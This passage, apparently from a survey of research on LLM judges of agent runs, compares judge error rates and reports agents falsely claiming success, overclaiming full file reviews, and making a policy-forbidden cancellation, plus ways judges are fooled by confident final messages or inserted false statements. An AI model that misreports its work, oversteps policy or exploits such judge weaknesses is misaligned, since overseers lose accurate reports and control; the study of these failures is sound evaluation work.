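People disagree about these runs too. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. The outside annotators for CUAVerifierBench agreed on 79.6% of runs when they worked alone, with a kappa of 0.57.

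Those annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%) after reading the output of the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues' own judge. Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Agreement between annotators rose to 82.5%, but kappa fell to 0.53 because the annotators now marked more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

Some of these flips clearly corrected mistakes. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters but didn't choose the cheapest car shown in the results. Other flips had more to do with how much evidence the annotator required. In another task, an annotator had accepted the agent's list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, then changed the verdict because no screenshot showed them.

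The published error rates for the 106 runs use the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. This favours the Universal Verifier and may make the older judges look more lenient than they were. The reported figures imply that the number of runs labelled correct fell from about 29 to 17, so some passes that were correct under the first labels became false accepts.

The WebVoyager judge's high false-accept rate with GPT-4o, its original model, doesn't depend on the relabelling. Even if the judge had passed all 12 or so of the relabelled runs, its rate under the first labels would still have been about 53%. With GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 17% instead of 28%, so that rate might depend on the relabelling.

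AgentRewardBench's labels may also count some failed runs as successes. Rosset and colleagues disputed 8 of the 30 successes they re-examined, all from runs that ended within the step budget. In one task, the agent had to find the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It opened one with a phone screenshot, and the original annotators accepted it.

With a sample of 30, the share of disputed successes could be from about 14% to 44%. If 27% of labelled successes were really failures, and the GPT-4o judge passed those as often as the rest, its false-accept rate would rise from 13% to about 19% and its precision would fall from 70% to about 51%. Rosset and colleagues didn't report a similar check of the runs labelled as failures, so some of those may really have been successes.

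### Which rates can be compared?

The AgentRewardBench and retest rates below are calculated from published precision, recall and success rates. The others are as Rosset and colleagues report them.

| Judge and model | Date | Runs | Reference label | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | Apr 2025 | AgentRewardBench, 1,106 | Experts | 27% | 18% |
| Lù and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o with page text | Apr 2025 | AgentRewardBench, 1,106 | Experts | 13% | 17% |
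| Lù and colleagues' judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | Apr 2025 | AgentRewardBench, 1,106 | Experts | 12% | 24% |
| Subramanian's prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nov 2026 | AgentRewardBench, 292 | Experts (first label) | 2% | 65% |
| Subramanian's prompt, GPT-5.6 without reasoning | Nov 2026 | AgentRewardBench, 292 | Experts (first label) | 8.5% | 37% |
| Subramanian's prompt, GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Nov 2026 | AgentRewardBench, 292 | Experts (first label) | 7% | 35% |
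| Subramanian's prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 | Nov 2026 | AgentRewardBench, 292 | Experts (first label) | 3% | 46% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | Apr 2026 | WebTailBench, 140 | In-house experts | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | Apr 2026 | WebTailBench, 140 | In-house experts | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Apr 2026 | WebTailBench, 140 | In-house experts | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | Apr 2026 | WebTailBench, 140 | In-house experts | 7% | 57% |
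| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | Apr 2026 | Online-Mind2Web, 106 | Annotators who had seen a verifier's verdict | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | Apr 2026 | Online-Mind2Web, 106 | Annotators who had seen a verifier's verdict | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Apr 2026 | Online-Mind2Web, 106 | Annotators who had seen a verifier's verdict | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | Apr 2026 | Online-Mind2Web, 106 | Annotators who had seen a verifier's verdict | 26% | 29% |

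Rows with the same entry under "Runs" are comparable because the judges evaluated the same work and were scored against the same labels. The cleanest comparisons are between two models used in the same judge, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge on the 140 WebTailBench runs.

The 2025 and 2026 rows for AgentRewardBench share some runs, but the judges had different inputs and instructions, so the difference between the rows can't be attributed to newer models. Rates from AgentRewardBench, WebTailBench and Online-Mind2Web shouldn't be ranked against each other. For the same agent, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o scored 45% on one set and 60% on another, and either the tasks or the labels could explain the gap.

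## Why do judges believe an agent's report when the task was not done?

A judge that reads a transcript depends heavily on what the agent wrote in it. If the agent says it has issued a refund, the judge may treat the claim as proof, or may never see the record that would contradict it. Customer-service tasks are useful for studying both problems because the company's database shows what happened.

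### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani collected 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench by agents from eight model families. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of them as failed, and Advani sorted these by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases like "has been processed" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed run with a claim and no admission counted as a "false success".

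The search found 616 false successes (36% of the failures) and 753 honest failures. The other 361 runs contained both kinds of wording or neither. A person who checked 200 runs from the two clear groups agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. They were common in the airline and retail tasks (45% and 47% of failures) but rare in telecom (3%), where the simulated customer can also act on the system and check the result. That check may discourage false claims, but telecom is only one domain, and its other differences could also explain the low rate.

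Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments. Its agents can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels didn't depend on phrases. Agents declared success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a declared status. They declared success 2,014 times in total, so 71% of those declarations were false. The figures cover only two of the four agent designs because the other two never declared failure. The agents also used old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

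Newer agents misreport their work too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent read no distinctive content. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A judge could catch these false claims by comparing the agent's report with its tool calls, but not by reading the report alone.

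### Judges barely separated false successes from real ones

To test judges on τ²-bench, Advani gave five models about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence in that verdict. Advani converted these answers into a failure score from 0 to 1.

The results use AUROC, which here is the probability that a false success gets a higher failure score than a real success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike a false-accept rate, AUROC doesn't depend on the passing threshold. But if a judge's AUROC is near 0.5, a stricter threshold will reject real successes at nearly the same rate as false ones.

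| Judge | Full transcript | Final message removed | Checklist added | All agent messages removed | Turn-by-turn check | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | not tested |
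| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65. With so few runs, each value is uncertain by about ±0.08, so most differences between prompts could be due to chance.

The last column is the most surprising because the judge did poorly even though it received the expected actions and the scoring criteria, which the agent never had. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the result. Defects in τ²-bench's grader may explain part of it, because wrong reference labels would make even a good judge look worse.

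### Did confident language mislead the judges?

Advani argues that the judges took confident closing messages as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave runs in which the agent admitted failure an average failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which it claimed success. Part of this gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed.

Comparing failed runs only with each other avoids that problem. All five judges tended to judge false successes more favorably than honest failures, under all five prompts Advani used for this comparison. But one of those prompts removed everything the agent had said, so the judges must also have used other signs, such as a tool call that transferred the customer to a human.

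In the most direct test, GPT-4o took runs where the agent had failed and admitted it, and rewrote only the last message to confidently report success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). A confident message can therefore cause a false accept by itself, though most verdicts stayed the same.

Claims can also sway judges that have tools to inspect the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added a false statement about the outcome to the judge's instructions, which overturned up to 40% of its correct verdicts. Inserting the statement among the agent's own messages had about half the effect. The TeamBench verifiers that repeated an executor's claim of completion may have made a similar mistake.

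Advani concludes that long sequences of actions, rather than confident language, persuaded the judges on AppWorld. These judges saw the agent's calls to the apps, and sometimes the task, but not the responses. The evidence for this explanation is weaker because no experiment varied the length of the sequence while keeping the rest of the run the same.

The AppWorld scores also need a different interpretation, because all 200 runs in that test had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report of failure. A perfect judge would give every run the same high failure score and get an AUROC of 0.5. We can therefore learn little about false accepts from the best result, GPT-4o's 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.27 with a checklist is more informative, because it means the judge usually rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures.

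Screenshots can mislead a judge in a similar way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accepted a screen because it resembled the intended one, overlooked an unfinished part of the task, or missed a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest".

### A word-count detector found more false successes

Advani also trained a simple detector that counts words and word pairs in a transcript and learns which ones are typical of false successes. If reviewers checked the 10% of runs that the detector ranked as most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best judge instead.

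These figures come from samples with different shares of false successes. The published precision and recall imply a share of about 7% in the detector's sample and 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags one run in ten can find only 22% of them. With its error rates unchanged, the judge would find about 16% of the false successes in the detector's sample, still far fewer than the detector finds.

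The 72% is probably too high for new tasks. The detector's reported recall at three flag rates implies an AUROC of about 0.91, but it scored 0.83 on tasks that were absent from its training data. Also, half of the runs it flagged at the 10% rate were real successes.

The labels came from phrases in the text, so the detector could simply have learned to recognise those phrases. Advani removed the 30 most influential words and phrases, and the AUROC barely changed. A version that never saw the last message scored 0.92, although this test didn't use new tasks.

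The detector transferred poorly between domains. Versions trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged between 0.66 and 0.70. The simplest version reached 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector that compares a run's text with successful runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer. A company could use such a detector to choose runs for review, but would need to recalibrate it whenever the tasks or customers changed.

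### Consistent verdicts can be consistently wrong

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-4.1 mini judged every transcript twice and gave the same verdict both times for 98.2% of them. But its verdicts agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark marked as failed, a false-accept rate of 92%. It rejected only 17 of the 1,153 episodes that the benchmark passed. The judge and the benchmark agreed on 56.2% of episodes, barely more than the 53% expected by chance given how often each passed an episode (kappa = 0.07).

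The repeat rate is high partly because the judge passed nearly everything. If it had passed a random 95% of episodes each time, it would still have repeated its verdict about 90% of the time. Repeating a test can reveal random variation in the verdicts, but not errors the judge makes every time.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the judge's or the benchmark's verdicts, to check which of the two was wrong. By their labels, weighted to represent the full set, the agent failed the customer's task in 43% of episodes. The judge had passed 92% of those, so errors in the benchmark's scoring can't explain the judge's leniency. Im's "false pass" figure of 39.9% is a share of all episodes rather than of failed ones.

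Other kinds of judgement show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges that compared pairs of written answers. Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for repeatability, but its kappa against the correct answers on one benchmark was only 0.29. It also tended to favour an answer because of its position in the pair, and it showed this bias in every repeat of the test.

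A consistent judge can be too strict as well. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to judge 660 τ-bench runs, it called 99% of them failures. Its AUROC was 0.43, no better than chance. On those tasks, a correct run and a failed one can both end with a polite transfer to a human, and only the database shows which run was correct.

### When the report is true but the action was forbidden

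In one of Im's episodes, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the agent is not allowed to cancel under company policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The agent did what it said it had done, and a judge without the policy cannot tell that the cancellation was forbidden.

The human labels identified 11 episodes in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. Im tested three models as judges on the 120 labelled episodes, giving them complete transcripts, with or without the policy. For comparison, Im used a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

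The error rates below concern the customer's task as a whole. They are calculated from Im's weighted results.

| Evaluator | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
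| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |

Without the policy, the newest model judged much better than the other two. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The policy made no clear difference to the two older models. Giving the models the missing policy was therefore not enough to make any of them a good judge.

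The simple rule scored perfectly on forbidden changes partly because of how Im defined them. An episode counted as one of the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the benchmark's answer key didn't call for, and the rule rejects every such episode. The rule also needs that part of the answer key, which a company would have to write for each type of request. When used to judge the whole task, the rule passed half of the failed episodes because it can't check whether a change was the right one. Its balanced accuracy was 73%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's without the policy.

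The rule is still worth adding to a judge because it takes almost no compute to run and catches a serious type of error that most of these judges missed.

Missing evidence can also make a verifier reject correct work. In another part of the study, a model reviewed some database changes before the agent could make them, but it saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950. The reviewer rejected a valid change five times, partly because it couldn't confirm the status. The system then blocked the change. The judge later passed the episode because the conversation was polite, even though the customer never got the change.

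### Comparing each faulty run with its clean copy

Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of runs with the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, and it flagged their clean originals just as often. Mohammadi measures this with paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. A score of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and no clean one, and 0 means the fault makes no difference to how often it flags a run. The judge scored 0 on all four types, even where its recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged) was 76%.

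The apparent differences in detection between fault types came from differences in the refund requests. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a human. Two of the fault types could occur only in refund cases, so the judge seemed especially good at catching them. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on newer software, recall for the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

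The judge did much better when it was shown more of the run. The same 14-billion-parameter model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same prompt flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it had 99% recall but did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

The successful judge had more evidence and different instructions, so Mohammadi tested the two changes separately in October. These are the results for the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged.

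| What the judge saw | What it was told to do | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The model needed to see the agent's steps, and telling it to check them helped only when they were visible. The instruction mattered for less obvious faults. When the model could see the steps but was told to judge the reply, it still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or skipped the eligibility check, but it missed most runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

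### Why did step-by-step checking work in one study and not the other?

Advani's judges also saw the agent's steps. When one prompt told them to go through the transcript turn by turn, their AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.59.

One difference is that Mohammadi's prompt listed the eight parts of the refund procedure and described each type of fault the judge might find. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt contained neither the company's policy nor the expected actions. A separate test in Advani's study supplied the expected actions but didn't tell the judge to work through each turn, so the study never tried the combination that worked for Mohammadi.

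The refund-desk runs were also much simpler. Every clean run followed the same short script, and every faulty one differed from it by a single edit, so a judge could succeed by noticing any departure from the script. Conversations on τ²-bench vary far more, and an agent can complete a request in several ways. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it reject most of the correct work on τ²-bench, which suggests that this difference matters.

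Detection also depends on the type of failure. Advani's turn-by-turn scores of 0.46 to 0.59 cover only failures in which the agent claimed success. The closest equivalent at the refund desk is a correct run with an invented statement added to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The step-checking judge caught 9 of these 50 faults. Eight of the nine involved the same sentence about a voucher, and the judge caught 1 of the 42 runs with the other three sentences. In one miss, it reviewed all six steps correctly, then approved the run even though no step supported the added claim.

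The two studies largely agree about false claims. Neither found a judge that reliably compared the agent's final message with what the agent had done, although step-by-step checking worked very well for finding mistakes in the procedure.

In Mohammadi's unscripted runs, where a model handled the refund requests itself, the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that an automatic check had marked as faulty, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the planted stops, the agent said it was still looking into the request. In all seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as though it had resolved the request.

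## Why does a checker that can see the evidence still approve wrong work?

Some of the judges described so far passed wrong work because they never received the evidence against it. But judges that receive every screenshot and action also approve failed runs. They may lean towards approval regardless of the evidence, be unable to work out what a correct result would look like, or make the same mistake as the agent.

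### Agreement bias on web and desktop tasks

Andrade and colleagues use the name "agreement bias" for a model's tendency to approve an agent's work despite visible flaws. They measured it on about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena for web tasks and OSWorld for desktop tasks. The web agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded 47% of the time, and the desktop agent, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded 22% of the time. Each judge received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, but not the agent's reasoning. It had to answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as a pass. The benchmarks' code graders supplied the reference labels.

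The study covered 12 models in 14 settings, because two models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. False-accept rates ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a median of 44%. False-reject rates were much lower, between 4% and 20%. The table shows nine of the settings. The overall rates are simple averages of the rates on the two benchmarks.

| Judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | False accepts, VisualWebArena | False accepts, OSWorld |
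|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 22% | 14% | 29% | 14% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 29% | 12% | 41% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 48% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 36% | 8% | 45% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 7% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 8% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 4% | 69% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 4% | 74% | 58% |

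GPT-5 was stricter than the other judges, but it was also better at telling the two kinds of run apart. Its balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 65% for Flash-Lite.

The judges wrongly approved short runs most often. On average, the judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a Qwen3 model) passed 59% of the failed OSWorld runs that ended within 10 steps, but only 11% of those that went past 30. In the long failures, the agent had often gone far off course, for example by deleting files or repeatedly opening irrelevant applications. These long runs made up about half of all OSWorld failures, which helps explain the lower false-accept rates on that benchmark. The same effect probably lowered the rates on AgentRewardBench, where most of the failed runs had exceeded their step budget.

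### A judge that explains away the missing steps

In one failed VisualWebArena run, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with "killer" on the packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped without comparing prices or checking out.

A judge instructed to reason step by step passed the run. Its explanation was that the agent had added the cheapest deodorant with the right wording to the cart and so had done everything necessary. No screenshot showed that this deodorant was the cheapest. The judge had taken the word "cheapest" from the task and restated it as an observation. A second judge, given the benchmark's own criteria for this type of task, passed the run with much the same explanation.

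The model apparently knew how to do the task properly. Given only the task and the opening screenshot, it listed the usual steps, which included sorting by price, looking for the word on the packaging and checking out. It failed to apply these steps once it had the agent's run in front of it. (Having the judge write such a list before it sees the run is the basis of Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification.)

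In a similar run with a red blanket, the judge did notice that the agent had not compared prices, and it called the agent's claim to have found the least expensive blanket misleading. It still passed the run, on the grounds that the user wanted a red blanket and one was in the cart. A written rationale is therefore weak evidence that the judge checked the requirements, since it may even include the flaw that should have led to a rejection.

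### Why a majority vote doesn't help

One response to unreliable verdicts is to ask the judge several times and take the most common answer. Andrade and colleagues tried this with eight verdicts per run, along with other changes to the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Setting | VisualWebArena: false accepts | False rejects | OSWorld: false accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 56% | 9% | 40% | 3% |
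| Written reasoning, then verdict | 53% | 10% | 37% | 3% |
| Same, majority of eight | 52% | 8% | 38% | 3% |
| Same, only two possible labels | 64% | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| Extended reasoning | 45% | 10% | 27% | 5% |
| Extended reasoning, majority of eight | 45% | 9% | 29% | 5% |

Voting changed the false-accept rate by no more than two points in either direction because individual verdicts on failed runs were often wrong. Andrade and colleagues collected 7,280 verdicts on VisualWebArena, eight for each of the 910 runs. On failed runs, a randomly chosen verdict was right only 48% of the time.

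A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common. If nine independent verdicts each had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right 90% of the time. If the chance were 48%, the majority would be right only 45% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single verdict.

Real verdicts aren't independent either. The 48% is an average over runs that the judge nearly always rejects, runs that it nearly always passes, and some in between. Voting can help only with the runs in between, and only when the judge's more common verdict is the correct one. In an extreme case, Im's customer-service judge passed nearly everything and almost always repeated its verdicts, so voting can't help it.

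Asking the judge for a score instead of a verdict has the same problem. When the judge rated its confidence in the agent's work from 1 to 10, 74% of runs scored in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half had succeeded. A stricter threshold can't separate correct runs from failed ones if both have the top score.

### What made the bias weaker or stronger?

Extended reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more than any other change in the table. Compared with brief reasoning, it lowered the judge's false-accept rate by 8 percentage points on VisualWebArena and 10 on OSWorld, and it added almost no false rejects. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-235B, whose false-accept rate on VisualWebArena fell only from 53% to 50%.

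The choice of labels also mattered. With only "success" and "failure" available, the judge passed 64% of failed web runs. Adding a third option, "partial success", lowered this to 53% and left the false-reject rate at 10%. The judge can use the extra label for incomplete runs that it would otherwise pass. Finer scales gave no further benefit, and judges rarely used an "uncertain" option when they had one. On OSWorld, the third label made a difference of only two points.

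The same judge approved a larger share of failures when the agent was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 37% of the failures of web agents built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded about a third of the time. It approved 53% of the failures of the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which succeeded 47% of the time. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, the rate rose from 58% for the GPT-4o agent to 72% for the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent.

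The agent's strength may not be the only reason. The strongest agent was from the same model family as both judges, and its failures came from different, probably harder tasks than the other agents' failures.

### Does training cause the bias?

Andrade and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters may reward an agreeable answer over a true one. Pretraining may also leave a model with knowledge that it can use only when the prompt presents the question in a certain way.

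Both ideas are conjectures that draw on other research. The study trained no models, and it didn't compare models before and after training on human ratings. Its measurements show that the judges lean towards approval, but not why. The deodorant run fits the second idea, since the model could list the right steps when asked separately. But it fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that a model shown a plausible sequence of actions tends to describe it as the right one.

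### When the verifier can't work out the answer

A judge of the deodorant run only had to notice that some steps were missing. Other checks require the verifier to solve a problem itself, so their accuracy depends on its ability.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this with exam-style problems, where they could change one factor at a time. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both a solver, which writes a solution, and a verifier, which reads the problem and the solution and decides, without an answer key, whether the answer is correct. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

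Harder problems made verifiers reject more correct answers, but they had no consistent effect on false accepts. One verifier in this work rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers in model training.

Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier is more likely to get the wrong answer and so reject a correct one. By the same logic, it will usually reject an incorrect answer too, unless it has made the same mistake as the solver.

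The solver's strength had a much larger effect on false accepts. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a far better solver. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and picked one wrong solution per solver for each problem, so the stronger solvers' errors didn't come from a harder set of problems.

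Whether a verifier catches an error seems to depend on how the solution goes wrong. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, a weak solver's work tended to contradict itself, and the verifier could catch the contradictions. A strong solver might overlook one case early on and then reason correctly from there, so every later step looked sound.

This helps explain why the most successful models in Zhang and colleagues' retail tests approved most of their own failed attempts. Even when the verifier stays the same, it approves better solvers' mistakes more often, so subtler mistakes are probably part of the reason.

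A stronger verifier helps on some problems and hardly at all on others. Zhou and colleagues compared each verifier's balanced accuracy with its own success rate as a solver:

- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the two rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy in maths levelled off at around 65%. In the other two subjects it hardly rose at all with the verifier's ability, and in logical reasoning it was below the 50% that guessing would give.
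- On easy problems, solved 80% to 90% of the time, verifiers that were themselves right about 90% of the time or more differed widely, so solving ability was a poor guide to which of them would judge best.

Replacing a small verifier with a large one also helped little when the solver was strong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both missed most of the logical-reasoning errors made by Qwen2.5-72B, and GPT-4o missed more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

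These are short problems with a single right answer, and the models are older than those in current agents. But the web results agree where they overlap. Upgrading the judge from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash cut false accepts from 72% to 53% for the same agent, which succeeded about half the time on that benchmark.

### When the verifier makes the same mistake

Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself and passes any answer that matches its own. It passes a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong answer. Its false-accept rate is therefore how often it is wrong on the questions the solver got wrong, multiplied by how often their wrong answers match. If it is wrong on half of those questions and the wrong answers match 60% of the time, it passes 30% of the solver's errors. If the wrong answers matched only by chance among three wrong options, it would pass 17%.

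The 60% in this example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a well-designed wrong option attracts anyone who half knows the subject.

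Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy sometimes mattered more. On the 71-model leaderboard, having the same developer added about 2 points to the match rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the 349-model leaderboard, having the same developer added about 7 points and having the same architecture about 8, while higher accuracy added only about 5.

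Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by more if they came from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

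Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that read free-text answers. Nine judges each marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble each other by being right. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but was still clear for every judge.

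In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If those accuracies also held for the free-text answers, Qwen2.5-72B must have passed at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

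### Self-checking compared with checking by another family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares how models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The study used 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions.

Their main measure is *verifier gain*, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Imagine a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Its share of correct final answers approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain is the improvement that the verifier makes possible. If *s* is the solver's accuracy, then

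precision = *s* × recall ÷ (*s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × false-accept rate).

If a solver is right half the time and a verifier has 90% recall, a false-accept rate of 30% gives a precision of 75%, a gain of 25 points over the solver's own accuracy. At a false-accept rate of 80%, precision falls to 53% and the gain to 3 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero. This measure of gain is somewhat optimistic, because retries don't help on a problem that the solver never gets right. Still, in trials with 144 solver–verifier pairs and up to ten attempts per problem, the predicted gains tracked the real ones well.

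Self-checking gave the smallest gains, checking models in the same family gave slightly larger ones, and checking models from other families gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems had higher false-accept rates on answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly lower rates on answers from other families.

One reason may be that recent models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a Qwen3 solution still contains an error, the model that wrote it has probably already missed that error once, so it is unlikely to find it on a second check.

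Lu, Teehan and colleagues also measured how similar two models' written solutions were, and found that verifiers passed more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families. This result is more useful than the family comparison because the families in the study overlap. Its "DeepSeek" models, for instance, are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's output.

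The study also found that additional reasoning training made two generations of Qwen models pass more wrong answers when checking their own work, but made them more useful as checkers of other model families. If the training had simply taught the models to approve everything, they should have become worse at both. But the models were trained on problem solving, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of human ratings.

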